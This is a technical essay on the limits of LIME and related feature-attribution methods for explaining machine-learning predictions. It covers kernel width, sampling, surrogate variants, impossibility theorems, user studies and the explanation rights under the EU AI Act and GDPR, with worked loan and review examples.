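The coefficient of "good" has changed sign, though the model is unchanged. A linear formula leaves out the interaction of −0.60 between the two words, so the absolute errors on the four texts must add up to 0.60. With equal weights, the error was 0.15 on each text. With the new weights, it is 0.04 for the review, 0.08 for each single word and 0.40 for the empty text, which has the lowest weight.

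| Weights for full text, one word removed, both removed | "not" | "good" | Surrogate's output for the review (model: 0.10) | Surrogate's output for the empty text (model: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.50 | +0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.68 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Narrowest limit | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which LIME's kernel produces at a width of about 1.2, "good" disappears from the explanation, as $x_2$ did. In the limit as the kernel width approaches zero, the surrogate matches the model exactly on the review and on each single deletion, but it gives the empty text an impossible probability of 1.10.

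The kernel width determines what the surrogate's weights measure. In the narrowest limit, they show how the output changes if someone deletes only one word from the review. Deleting "not" raises the output by 0.80 and deleting "good" raises it by 0.20. With equal sample weights, the surrogate's weights show how much a word changes the output on average, when the other word is as likely to be absent as present. Sample weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give a blend in which a word's effect beside the other word counts four times as much as its effect alone. Probably nobody would want to know this blended effect, but a kernel width that nobody chose deliberately will usually produce one like it.

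The narrowest kernel is not always best, even for a reader who only wants to know about this particular review. For the review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", the narrowest fit gives both words a weight of zero, just as deleting one word at a time does. A similar problem arises with images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) tracks the output of an Inception network as a photograph is gradually blanked out. Where the network is very confident, its output hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and, judging by it, no part of the picture would seem to matter.

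The reported fit does not show which width to use. Changing the weights from equal to 1, 0.5 and 0.1 raises $R^2$ from 0.74 to 0.89 because $R^2$ uses the same weights as the fit, so the growing error on the empty text counts for little. Each surrogate is the best fit for its weights, but their coefficients for "good" have opposite signs.

### Too few copies near the input

For longer texts, LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different weights. Knab and colleagues call this a stability problem and point out that a user who sees the explanation change can't tell whether the model or the method caused it.

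Drawing more copies reduces the random error in each word's weight. For "not good" with equally weighted copies, the typical error is about 0.03 with 100 copies and 0.004 with 5,000. An error of 0.03 would rarely flip the sign of a weight of +0.10. In a long text, though, many words may have weights within 0.03 of each other, in which case the six words that LIME displays can differ between runs.

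A narrow kernel makes the shortage worse. Suppose a text has 20 different words and LIME removes each one independently with probability 1/2. At a kernel width of 3, the 5,000 weighted copies are equivalent to about 4,700 equally weighted ones. At a width of 1, they are equivalent to about 100. At still narrower widths, the fit depends mainly on copies that lack just one or two words, and a sample of 5,000 contains about one such copy on average. Drawing the number of words first, as the 2016 paper does, produces more close copies.

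At very small kernel widths, LIME sets every coefficient in the surrogate to zero and so explains nothing. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports this result at a width of 0.1 for a random forest's outputs on wine data. Nearly all the kernel weight had fallen on the original input, and a surrogate can match a single point with a constant. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 also changed how the columns ranked.

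A small width isn't enough to cause this by itself, since "not good" has sensible weights in the narrowest limit. The software's ridge penalty also contributes. At a width of 0.25, with 5,000 copies spread evenly over the four texts, the 2,500 copies that lack exactly one word have a combined weight below 0.0003. The penalty has a strength of 1 and outweighs them, so the weights of the two words shrink from −0.80 and −0.20 to almost exactly zero. A user might conclude that neither word matters.

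One repair is to draw copies near the input instead of drawing them everywhere and discounting most of them. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GLIME that does this by building the kernel weights into the random draw. For the 20-word text, GLIME would keep each word with probability 0.73 at a kernel width of 1, and all 5,000 copies would count fully. At a width of 0.5, it would keep each word with probability 0.98, so about 1,500 copies would lack at least one word and the rest would be identical to the original.

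Gaudel and colleagues go further with Smoothed LIME, which allows parts of an input to be partly present. It fades a patch of an image by a few per cent instead of blanking it out, and its fit approaches the gradient as the width shrinks. They compared it with LIME using the best width for each. On a logistic regression trained on COMPAS data, LIME found on average 52 per cent of the columns the model was known to use, and Smoothed LIME found all of them. For an image network on small colour photographs, $R^2$ was 0.55 with LIME and 0.84 with Smoothed LIME.

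These gains depend on the model being smooth. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local fit gives every feature a weight of zero. On the COMPAS data, Smoothed LIME's $R^2$ for a decision tree was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for LIME. The method also doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly present. Even where it works, the high $R^2$ is partly a result of fitting a smaller region, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. The fit describes the effect of fading a patch slightly, which may be quite different from the effect of removing it.

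Gaudel and colleagues also found that no single width suits every input. For three recordings of starlight explained with the same neural network, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. On the models whose features they knew, the explanations with the highest $R^2$ also tended to identify the right features. This gives users some reason to choose the width by $R^2$, though they still have to decide which question they want to ask.

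### Inputs that nobody would submit

LIME's copies are often very different from the inputs that the model was built for. A copy of a review may be missing half its words, and a copy of a frog photo may have grey patches over parts of the image. For tables, the official software draws each column separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg observe that the copies don't preserve even strong correlations in the training data. A row can therefore combine an age of 19 with 30 years of employment.

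LIME can test the model on combinations of features that nobody in the training data has, and training does not determine what the model outputs for them. Suppose a loan model uses income and tax paid, and every real applicant is either high on both or low on both. The model's probability of refusal is 0.2 when both are high and 0.8 when both are low. It also outputs 0.9 for a high income with low tax and 0.1 for a low income with high tax. If the four combinations count equally, LIME's weights for an applicant with a high income and high tax are −0.70 for tax and +0.10 for income. A high income therefore seems to make refusal slightly more likely, even though real applicants with high incomes are less likely to be refused than those with low incomes.

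The weight of +0.10 is a correct average of this model's behaviour over the four combinations, but whether it is a mistake to use it depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer checking how the model uses each column may find the artificial rows useful because they separate income from tax, while the applicant has no use for an average that includes people who can't exist.

Several variants of LIME try to make the copies realistic. CALIME, as Khadka and colleagues describe it, generates copies that preserve the causal relations between columns, which it infers from a reference data set. Other variants train a neural network to produce copies that resemble the training data. Both approaches need data that the user may not have. They also lose some of the benefit of LIME's random changes, because if income and tax always change together in the copies, the regression will divide the weight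 between them more or less arbitrarily.

The choice of replacement can hide a feature. In a test on a linear model of images, *What does LIME really see in images?* used black as the replacement colour. One patch was already black, so replacing it changed nothing, and LIME gave it a weight of zero even though the model had large coefficients there.

### A column with no link to the answer

Suppose a laboratory uses a machine to test blood for a disease, and the machine's readings drift from day to day. The reading for a patient, $x_1$, is the true level of some marker plus that day's drift. The reading for a sample of pure water, $x_2$, is the drift alone. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the drift and leaves the true level.

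The water reading is unrelated to the disease and varies from day to day in sick and healthy patients alike. But the model needs it, and its coefficient is as large as that of the blood reading. For a linear model, LIME's weights are proportional to the coefficients, so LIME will normally give the water reading a substantial weight. A doctor who sees that weight might conclude that a high water reading is a sign of health.

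Statisticians call a column like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another column. Stefan Haufe and colleagues argue that explanation methods mislead people when they give importance to such columns. In their view, a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical link with what the model predicts.

This objection rests on Haufe's criterion, which concerns the link between a column and the disease. LIME can't detect that link because it uses no data on who was actually ill. It measures how the model's output depends on the column, and here the surrogate follows the model well. The model does depend on $x_2$, so contaminating the water sample will change the diagnoses, which an engineer would want to know. The objection is still serious in practice, since doctors and scientists often read an explanation to learn about the disease.

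A developer can also deliberately build a harmful model whose LIME explanations look harmless.

### Surrogates that bend

Knab and colleagues sort LIME's problems into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They warn that these problems interact, so a variant that fixes one may worsen another. For instance, low fidelity can come from badly placed copies or from a surrogate that is too simple, and a more flexible surrogate does not fix the placement.

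HF-LIME, a variant described in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), draws altered copies of the input from within a ball around it and fits a formula made of straight pieces joined at bends. For example, the formula might add 0.02 to the output for every thousand euros of income above €40,000 and nothing below that. Shrestha and colleagues tested it on five tabular data sets with three kinds of model and six kernel widths. They measured error as the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's on 50,000 fresh inputs near the original.

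HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older variant that draws its copies in the same way but fits a straight line, had an error 47 per cent lower than LIME's. So most of the improvement seems to come from where the copies are placed, and a smaller part from letting the line bend. In a few cases LEMON did better than HF-LIME. For a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, LEMON's error was 0.228, against 0.287 for HF-LIME.

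LIME's own error in that case was 0.985, on a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5, and a least-squares line could do no worse than that on the inputs it was fitted to. LIME must therefore have fitted its line to inputs rather different from those in the test. That is a real fault if the user cares about the test inputs, but it means that the comparison exaggerates how badly a straight line performs.

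Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a more flexible surrogate. Their method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary decision tree to the copies, then replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition and adjusts all the splits together to match the model better. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular data sets. They measured fidelity by $R^2$ and stability by the similarity of explanations across repeated runs, with a score of 1 meaning the weights always had the same proportions.

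| Data set | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, ordinary tree | $R^2$, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |

The neural tree fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight data sets, all except Ames Housing, and sometimes by a wide margin. On the digits, it fitted better but gave less stable explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help a user who ran the method many times and could recognise the best result, but most users run it once.

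LIME's linear surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.297 on California Housing, which means it reproduced less than a third of the variation in the model's outputs. Someone who read only the weights would not know this. A tree with gradual splits is more accurate but harder to read, because it sends each input partly down every branch, so its output no longer follows from one short chain of rules.

Khadka and colleagues also use a simple surrogate, but they aim to fit it at the nearest part of the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Their method, ABLE, starts from random points near the input and alters each one slightly until the model's answer flips, then alters the result until the answer flips back. This yields pairs of points on either side of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to them gives the explanation. They tested four versions of ABLE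 on 18 combinations of data set and neural network, and one of the four versions had the highest fidelity in 16 of them.

For the applicant who earns €60,000 and owes €1,000, an accurate local surrogate always outputs "approve" and gives every column a weight of zero. ABLE would instead describe the distant boundary where debt reaches 40 per cent of income. That would help someone who wants to know what could turn the approval into a refusal, but it doesn't describe how the model treats applicants like her.

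### Right on average and wrong at the input

These measures of fit all average over many copies, but the user usually wants to understand one input. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) propose surrogates that must reproduce the model's output exactly at the input being explained, a condition they call anchoring. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8 per cent. An anchored explanation with two parts might attribute −3 points to her low debt and +11 points to her short credit history, which add up to 8.

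Koriche and colleagues compared LIME's surrogates with their own, which must match the model's output at the input, on classification and regression tasks. LIME's surrogates kept to the limit on the number of parts but systematically failed to match the model's output at the input. Their average error over the neighbourhood was nevertheless sometimes lower. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to LIME's lack of the matching requirement, since a line that doesn't have to pass through a particular point can fit the others better.

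The review "not good" illustrates this trade-off. With equal weights, LIME's surrogate outputs 0.25 for the review, while the model outputs 0.10, and the surrogate's squared errors over the four texts total 0.09. Forcing the surrogate to output 0.10 for the review, while keeping the intercept, gives $0.70 - 0.60\,[\text{not}]$, with a weight of zero for "good". This surrogate matches the model on the review, but its total squared error is 0.12, so it is worse by the usual measure.

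Koriche and colleagues prefer a measure they call relevance error. It measures how far the model's output for the original input differs from its outputs for other inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value. If the surrogate gives two loan applications the same value but the model approves one and refuses the other, the relevance error goes up. Their surrogates consistently had lower relevance error than LIME's, as one would expect of a method designed to reduce it.

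They also prove that, for an anchored surrogate with $k$ parts, the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the ordinary average error, where $\sigma$ here is a setting that grows as the neighbourhood shrinks. With six parts and $\sigma = 3$, the factor is about 1.3, so a small average error guarantees a small relevance error. With $\sigma = 0$, when all possible inputs count equally, the factor is 64 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

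Anchoring makes the surrogate's output correct at the input, but its weights can still be wrong. In the anchored fit for "not good", the surrogate outputs exactly 0.10 for the review but gives "good" a weight of zero, even though deleting "good" would raise the model's output by 0.20.

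## What a reader can infer from the explanation

People often read an explanation to predict what the model will do with other inputs. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision, and an engineer wants to know whether the model will classify the next husky in the snow as a wolf. A surrogate that follows the model closely helps with such predictions. But two models can get the same attributions and treat other inputs in opposite ways, even when the attributions are exact and the kernel width is deliberately chosen.

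### The same attribution and opposite advice

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with any attribution method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline:

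$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

$\Phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be the training data or a single input with every value set to zero. When a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose three lenders use models whose only input is yearly income and whose output is the probability of approval. An applicant earns €30,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. By completeness, her income's attribution is each model's output at €30,000 minus its output at zero.

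| Income | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| €20,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| €25,000 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| €30,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €35,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Attribution of income at €30,000 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

Lenders A and B give the applicant's income the same attribution, but a raise of €5,000 would improve her chances with A and reduce them with B. Lenders A and C treat anyone earning between €25,000 and €35,000 the same way as each other, yet her income gets a positive attribution from one and a negative one from the other. All three attributions are correct, but they measure the effect of her income relative to earning nothing, and she wants to know the effect of earning slightly more.

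The general proof follows the same pattern. It starts with any attribution and any two behaviours near the input that a reader wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling with income. It then constructs a model that rises near the input and follows a straight line farther out. Changing the slope of that line changes the average output over the baseline without affecting anything near the input, so some slope produces the chosen attribution. A falling model constructed in the same way gives the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the proof can then treat one feature at a time and leave the others out of the sum.

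The construction requires a class of models that includes ones with any given behaviour near the input and freely chosen linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition because they compute functions made of linear pieces. Linear models do not meet it, and for them the methods do recover how the output responds to the input. The construction also requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about.

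Suppose a reader who sees +0.30 advises the applicant to earn more with probability $q$, and otherwise advises against it. The advice is right with probability $q$ for lender A and $1-q$ for lender B. The reader could do equally well by tossing a weighted coin without looking at the attribution. In the theorem's terms,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is the probability that the reader recognises a falling model as falling, taken for the falling model where that probability is lowest. Specificity is defined the same way for rising models.

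This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that works for every model in the class, but an attribution could still be a good guide to most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. Attributions can therefore mislead even for models far simpler than a neural network.

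### Does the theorem cover LIME?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and they list LIME among those that do not. Completeness requires the words' weights to add up to the difference between the model's output for the review and its output for the empty text. For the review "not good", LIME with the narrower kernel gives the two words weights of −0.68 and −0.08, which add up to −0.76, but the model's output is only 0.40 below its output for the empty text. The two figures agree when the fit weights all the perturbed texts equally, because it then happens to return Shapley values. Since LIME is not complete in general, the theorem does not apply to it and does not prove that its weights are no better than chance.

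LIME can still give income the same weight for two models that treat it differently, if they differ only within a region the surrogate averages over. Suppose the program puts incomes from €25,000 to €35,000 in one bin. Lender D's model agrees with lender A's outside the bin, but inside it D's output falls from 0.55 to 0.45 as income rises, whereas A's rises from 0.45 to 0.55. If the program draws incomes evenly around the middle of the bin, both models average 0.50 there and income gets the same weight. The applicant on €30,000 can learn from that weight how people in her bin fare compared with people outside it, but not whether a raise of €2,000 would help.

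Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular data sets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three image data sets. They trained ten networks per data set and explained 20 inputs per network. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions showed whether raising the feature was better than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

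SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient methods did much better than chance on some, but not all, of the tabular tasks. Every method was near chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned fairly simple functions.

The study's version of LIME differs from the standard software. It samples 100 altered copies of the input from a normal distribution centered on that input and doesn't group feature values into bins, which suits questions about small changes. On images, it treats each pixel as a separate feature, whereas LIME normally uses patches of pixels. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and 100 copies are too few to determine a separate weight for each. The image results are therefore weak evidence about LIME as people use it. However, the small number of copies can't fully explain the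 poor results, since the exact gradient, which requires no sampling, did no better.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by querying the model directly. Someone who suspects that an X-ray model responds to a watermark can vary the watermark's pixels at random and watch the output. If the output can change only so fast, and that limit is known, enough random trials will almost certainly expose any response above a given size. For ten pixels and a limit of one unit of output per unit of input, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a response of over 1 per cent to a 5 per cent change in the pixels. The test would raise no false alarms.

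By default, LIME queries the model 5,000 times to explain one table row and condenses the results into a few weights. A user with a narrow question may learn more from querying the model than from the weights. For example, the bank needs only one query to find out whether an income of €36,000 would have been enough.

### Which models the explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns particular questions, such as whether raising a feature's value helps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether the reader learns anything substantial about the model from an explanation at all. They start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the reader considers possible. Seeing the output for one input narrows this to the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ of models that give that output. Seeing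 the explanation as well leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, of those models that would also receive the same explanation.

Excluding a few models is not enough. A reader who learns that a decision tree has no threshold at exactly €30,000 can discard some trees but still can't predict anything. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by Rademacher complexity:

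$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\, \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

To compute the complexity $R_n$ of a set of functions, we draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, toss a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the function in the set that best matches these labels. A set that can match any labels does not restrict the outputs on other inputs. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, such a set has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

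If the reader already knows that the model is linear, the gradient and output at one point are enough to identify the model exactly. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is completely faithful, but it doesn't narrow down any further which function the model computes.

The gradient at one point is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The function that best matches the random labels can be bent, in a tiny region around the explained input, until its gradient there equals the reported one. The region can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the function matches the labels as well as before. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several other kinds of explanation.

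| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Rule that holds for most of the inputs it covers | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
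| Another input with a different answer | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth |

SHAP belongs in this table even though, unlike the gradient, it takes account of outputs far from the input. A tree of unlimited depth can match any finite list of labels with branches so narrow that they hardly affect the averages from which SHAP calculates its values.

### How an explanation becomes informative

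One remedy is to know a limit on the model's curvature, which is how quickly its gradient can change. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the model's output at distance $r$ from the measured point differs from the straight-line prediction by at most $\beta r^2/2$. A limit on the gradient's size alone is not enough, because the slope could still reverse immediately after that point.

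Suppose the probability of approval rises by 0.02 per thousand euros at the applicant's current income, and this slope changes by at most 0.001 with each additional thousand. If her income rises by €5,000, she can expect the probability to increase by 0.10, plus or minus 0.0125. For a €20,000 raise, the predicted increase is 0.40, plus or minus 0.20. For €40,000, the margin of error grows to 0.80, and the prediction is almost useless.

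The other remedy is to have the explanation cover a whole region. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative if its size is limited and the gradients at neighbouring inputs are guaranteed to be similar. A rule without exceptions is informative even when the model could be a tree of any depth. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that its model refuses everyone who earns at most €35,000 and owes at least €15,000. This rule follows from the 40 per cent cut-off and settles the answer for every applicant in that range, whereas a list of weights on her own income and debt does not settle it for anyone else.

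A LIME user can offer a similar guarantee by checking the surrogate on every small edit of the input and reporting its largest error.

The best defence of LIME holds that reasons are facts about dependence. On this view, "The model refused her because of her debt" implies that the model would have answered differently for some other amount of debt, which is a claim about another input. This is hard to reconcile with the objection that an explanation concerns only one decision and need not reveal the whole function. Günther and colleagues also reply to this objection that explanation methods themselves examine the model's behaviour on other inputs.

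A more serious weakness is that the framework only classifies explanations as informative or uninformative. An explanation counts as informative if it lowers the complexity at all, even if it rules out almost nothing, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much a reader learns from it to future work. The negative results also assume very little about the model, but deployed models are not chosen at random from all differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues themselves point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature. It remains open whether a particular network's curvature is low enough for the explanations to be useful.

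### From a gradient at a point to LIME's average

Günther and colleagues group LIME with the gradient methods and expect many of their results to hold when a method averages gradients over a small neighbourhood. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) supports this comparison by showing that LIME, the plain gradient and six other methods all approximate the model locally, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. But the choice of neighbourhood greatly affects what a reader can infer.

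The function $f(x) = 0.5x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ looks like a straight line with a slope of 0.5, apart from ripples too small to matter. However, its gradient is 10.5 at $x = 0$ and −9.5 a short distance away. Günther and colleagues use functions like this as an example in which the gradient is not informative.

A linear fit weighted by a bell curve of width 1 gives a slope of almost exactly 0.5, because the ripples cancel out. More generally, if a function of one variable stays within $\varepsilon$ of a straight line, a fit of width $s$ gets the slope right to within about $0.8\,\varepsilon/s$. For this function, the error is at most 0.008. A LIME-style average therefore gives useful information about models of this kind, where the gradient at a point gives none, as long as the neighbourhood is much wider than the ripples.

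If the model could be any differentiable function, LIME's weights put no limit on its output for any particular other input, except in extreme cases. Such a function can pass through any finite list of points by having narrow spikes there. The spikes can change LIME's averages by arbitrarily little, and a slight adjustment elsewhere restores the weights exactly. The weights are still correct as averages, so the reader can learn from them how the output differs on average between copies with a word and copies without it, but not what the model does with any one copy.

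With text, a reader can work out how much the explanation leaves undetermined. Suppose LIME explains the review "not good" by fitting a surrogate to copies with words removed, all weighted equally. The reader knows the surrogate's coefficients, −0.50 for "not" and +0.10 for "good", its intercept of 0.65, and the model's output of 0.10 for the full review. The surrogate predicts 0.25 for that review, which is 0.15 too high. In a least-squares fit with an intercept, the errors sum to zero across all the copies and across the copies that contain a given word. The surrogate is therefore 0.15 too low for "not" and for "good", and 0.15 too high for the empty text. The reader can then calculate the model's outputs without running it on these texts, getting 0.30 for "not", 0.90 for "good" and 0.50 for the empty text.

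A three-word text has eight outputs and only five known numbers (three weights, the intercept and the output for the full text), so three remain free. With 20 different words, there are 1,048,576 outputs and 22 known numbers. The explanation still excludes some models, but to predict how a given edit changes the output, the reader has to assume that the model is roughly additive, and nothing in the weights supports that assumption.

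### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim a further limit when features are strongly correlated. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, and require a ranking to be faithful to the model, stay the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and order every pair of features without ties. They call the last requirement completeness, but it is unrelated to attributions adding up.

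When two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and free of ties. One training run can produce a model that relies mainly on the first feature, and another run can produce an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so if it has no ties, it will be wrong about one of them.

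The argument is valid, but it is little help in judging whether an explanation of one model is correct. If two models rely on different features, their explanations ought to differ. The theorem is about summarising several models with one ranking, which is narrower than the general limit on attribution that the title suggests. It also concerns global importance, while LIME explains single outputs. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist; SHAP has both. They checked their own proofs by computer, but that does not show that the assumptions behind their quantitative results hold for real models.

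Caraker and colleagues' empirical finding is more useful. They surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 per cent. Someone who wants to use an explanation to learn which features matter in the world, or what the bank's next model will do, should therefore be wary of a ranking from one training run. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The average describes a family of models, so it would not explain why the one model the bank used rejected a particular applicant.

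Correlation between features also affects local explanations of a single model. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on artificial data for which they knew the correct explanations. Correlation affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, and adding features worsened LIME's explanations in particular.

### What people manage to predict

The theorems describe what an ideal reader could infer from an explanation alone. Human readers bring other knowledge, which may make up for missing information, but they also make mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations improve people's predictions of a model's outputs. In one test, participants predicted outputs for new inputs before and after studying explained examples. The new inputs came without explanations, because a list of positive and negative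 weights can reveal the output. In another, participants saw an input and its output, then predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on text and tabular data. LIME helped participants predict the model's output on tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it helped on text. Most of the other methods showed no clear benefit. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. The tabular result shows that people can sometimes infer more from LIME than the worst-case theorems guarantee, perhaps because the model was fairly simple or because participants already had a good idea of how such features work.

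In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022), participants studied a classifier that separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then edited new reviews to make the classifier less confident. When the classifier was a linear model of the words, seeing its coefficients during practice helped. When it was a neural network, popular local explanations helped no more than having no explanation. People did manage to lower the network's confidence after seeing the word weights of a single linear model that imitated it on all reviews. A rough global surrogate was therefore more useful for new inputs than explanations of individual outputs, which is plausible because a local fit provides little information about inputs elsewhere.

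People are also poor at noticing when an explanation is false. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, with a neural network's prediction of whether each was positive or negative. In five reviews, the researchers highlighted the five words that mattered most according to the gradient. In the rest, they highlighted random words outside the top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words supported the prediction.

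| | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Accepted genuine highlights | 4.02 of 5 |
| Rejected random highlights | 2.41 of 5 |
| Correct judgements in total | 6.43 of 10 |

Someone who accepted everything would have scored 5. Participants accepted more than half of the random highlights, and Rahimi and Jain suspect that participants found ways to connect the words with a verdict they already knew. The study did not include LIME, and it asked people to judge whether words fitted a verdict, not to predict the model's output. Still, it suggests that reading an explanation is a bad way to check it, because a reader who knows the answer can often make sense of whatever words the explanation picks out. Checking the explanation therefore requires running the model on new input.

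### The legal right to an explanation

A rejected applicant usually cannot run the bank's model, so she depends on what the bank tells her. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

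Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether this also delays Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties but depends on the same classification. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

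The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment that she could not pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, but telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could suffice.

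A LIME weight does not by itself answer what-if questions, as Woodward requires of an explanation. If a bank tells a refused loan applicant that her debt contributed 0.3 towards refusal, she still doesn't know how much less she would have to owe. The bank can find out by querying its model, and could then tell her, for example, that she would have been approved at a debt of €12,000. LIME could help the bank decide which changes to try, but the bank would still need the queries to show whether those changes alter the decision.

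Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could be appropriate under the AI Act unless developers also guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. This claim is stronger than their theorems support. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, and a court might accept a short, correct statement that leaves most of the model unknown. Their argument is stronger against a bank that gives an applicant a list of weights and lets her infer what she would have to change.

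The bank also has an interest in what the explanation reveals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) combines legal, philosophical and technical arguments against using post-hoc explanations to meet duties to explain. Different methods and settings can give very different explanations of the same output, so a bank that expects a complaint can pick the most convenient one. In the "not good" example, changing the kernel width alone reversed the sign of the weight on "good".

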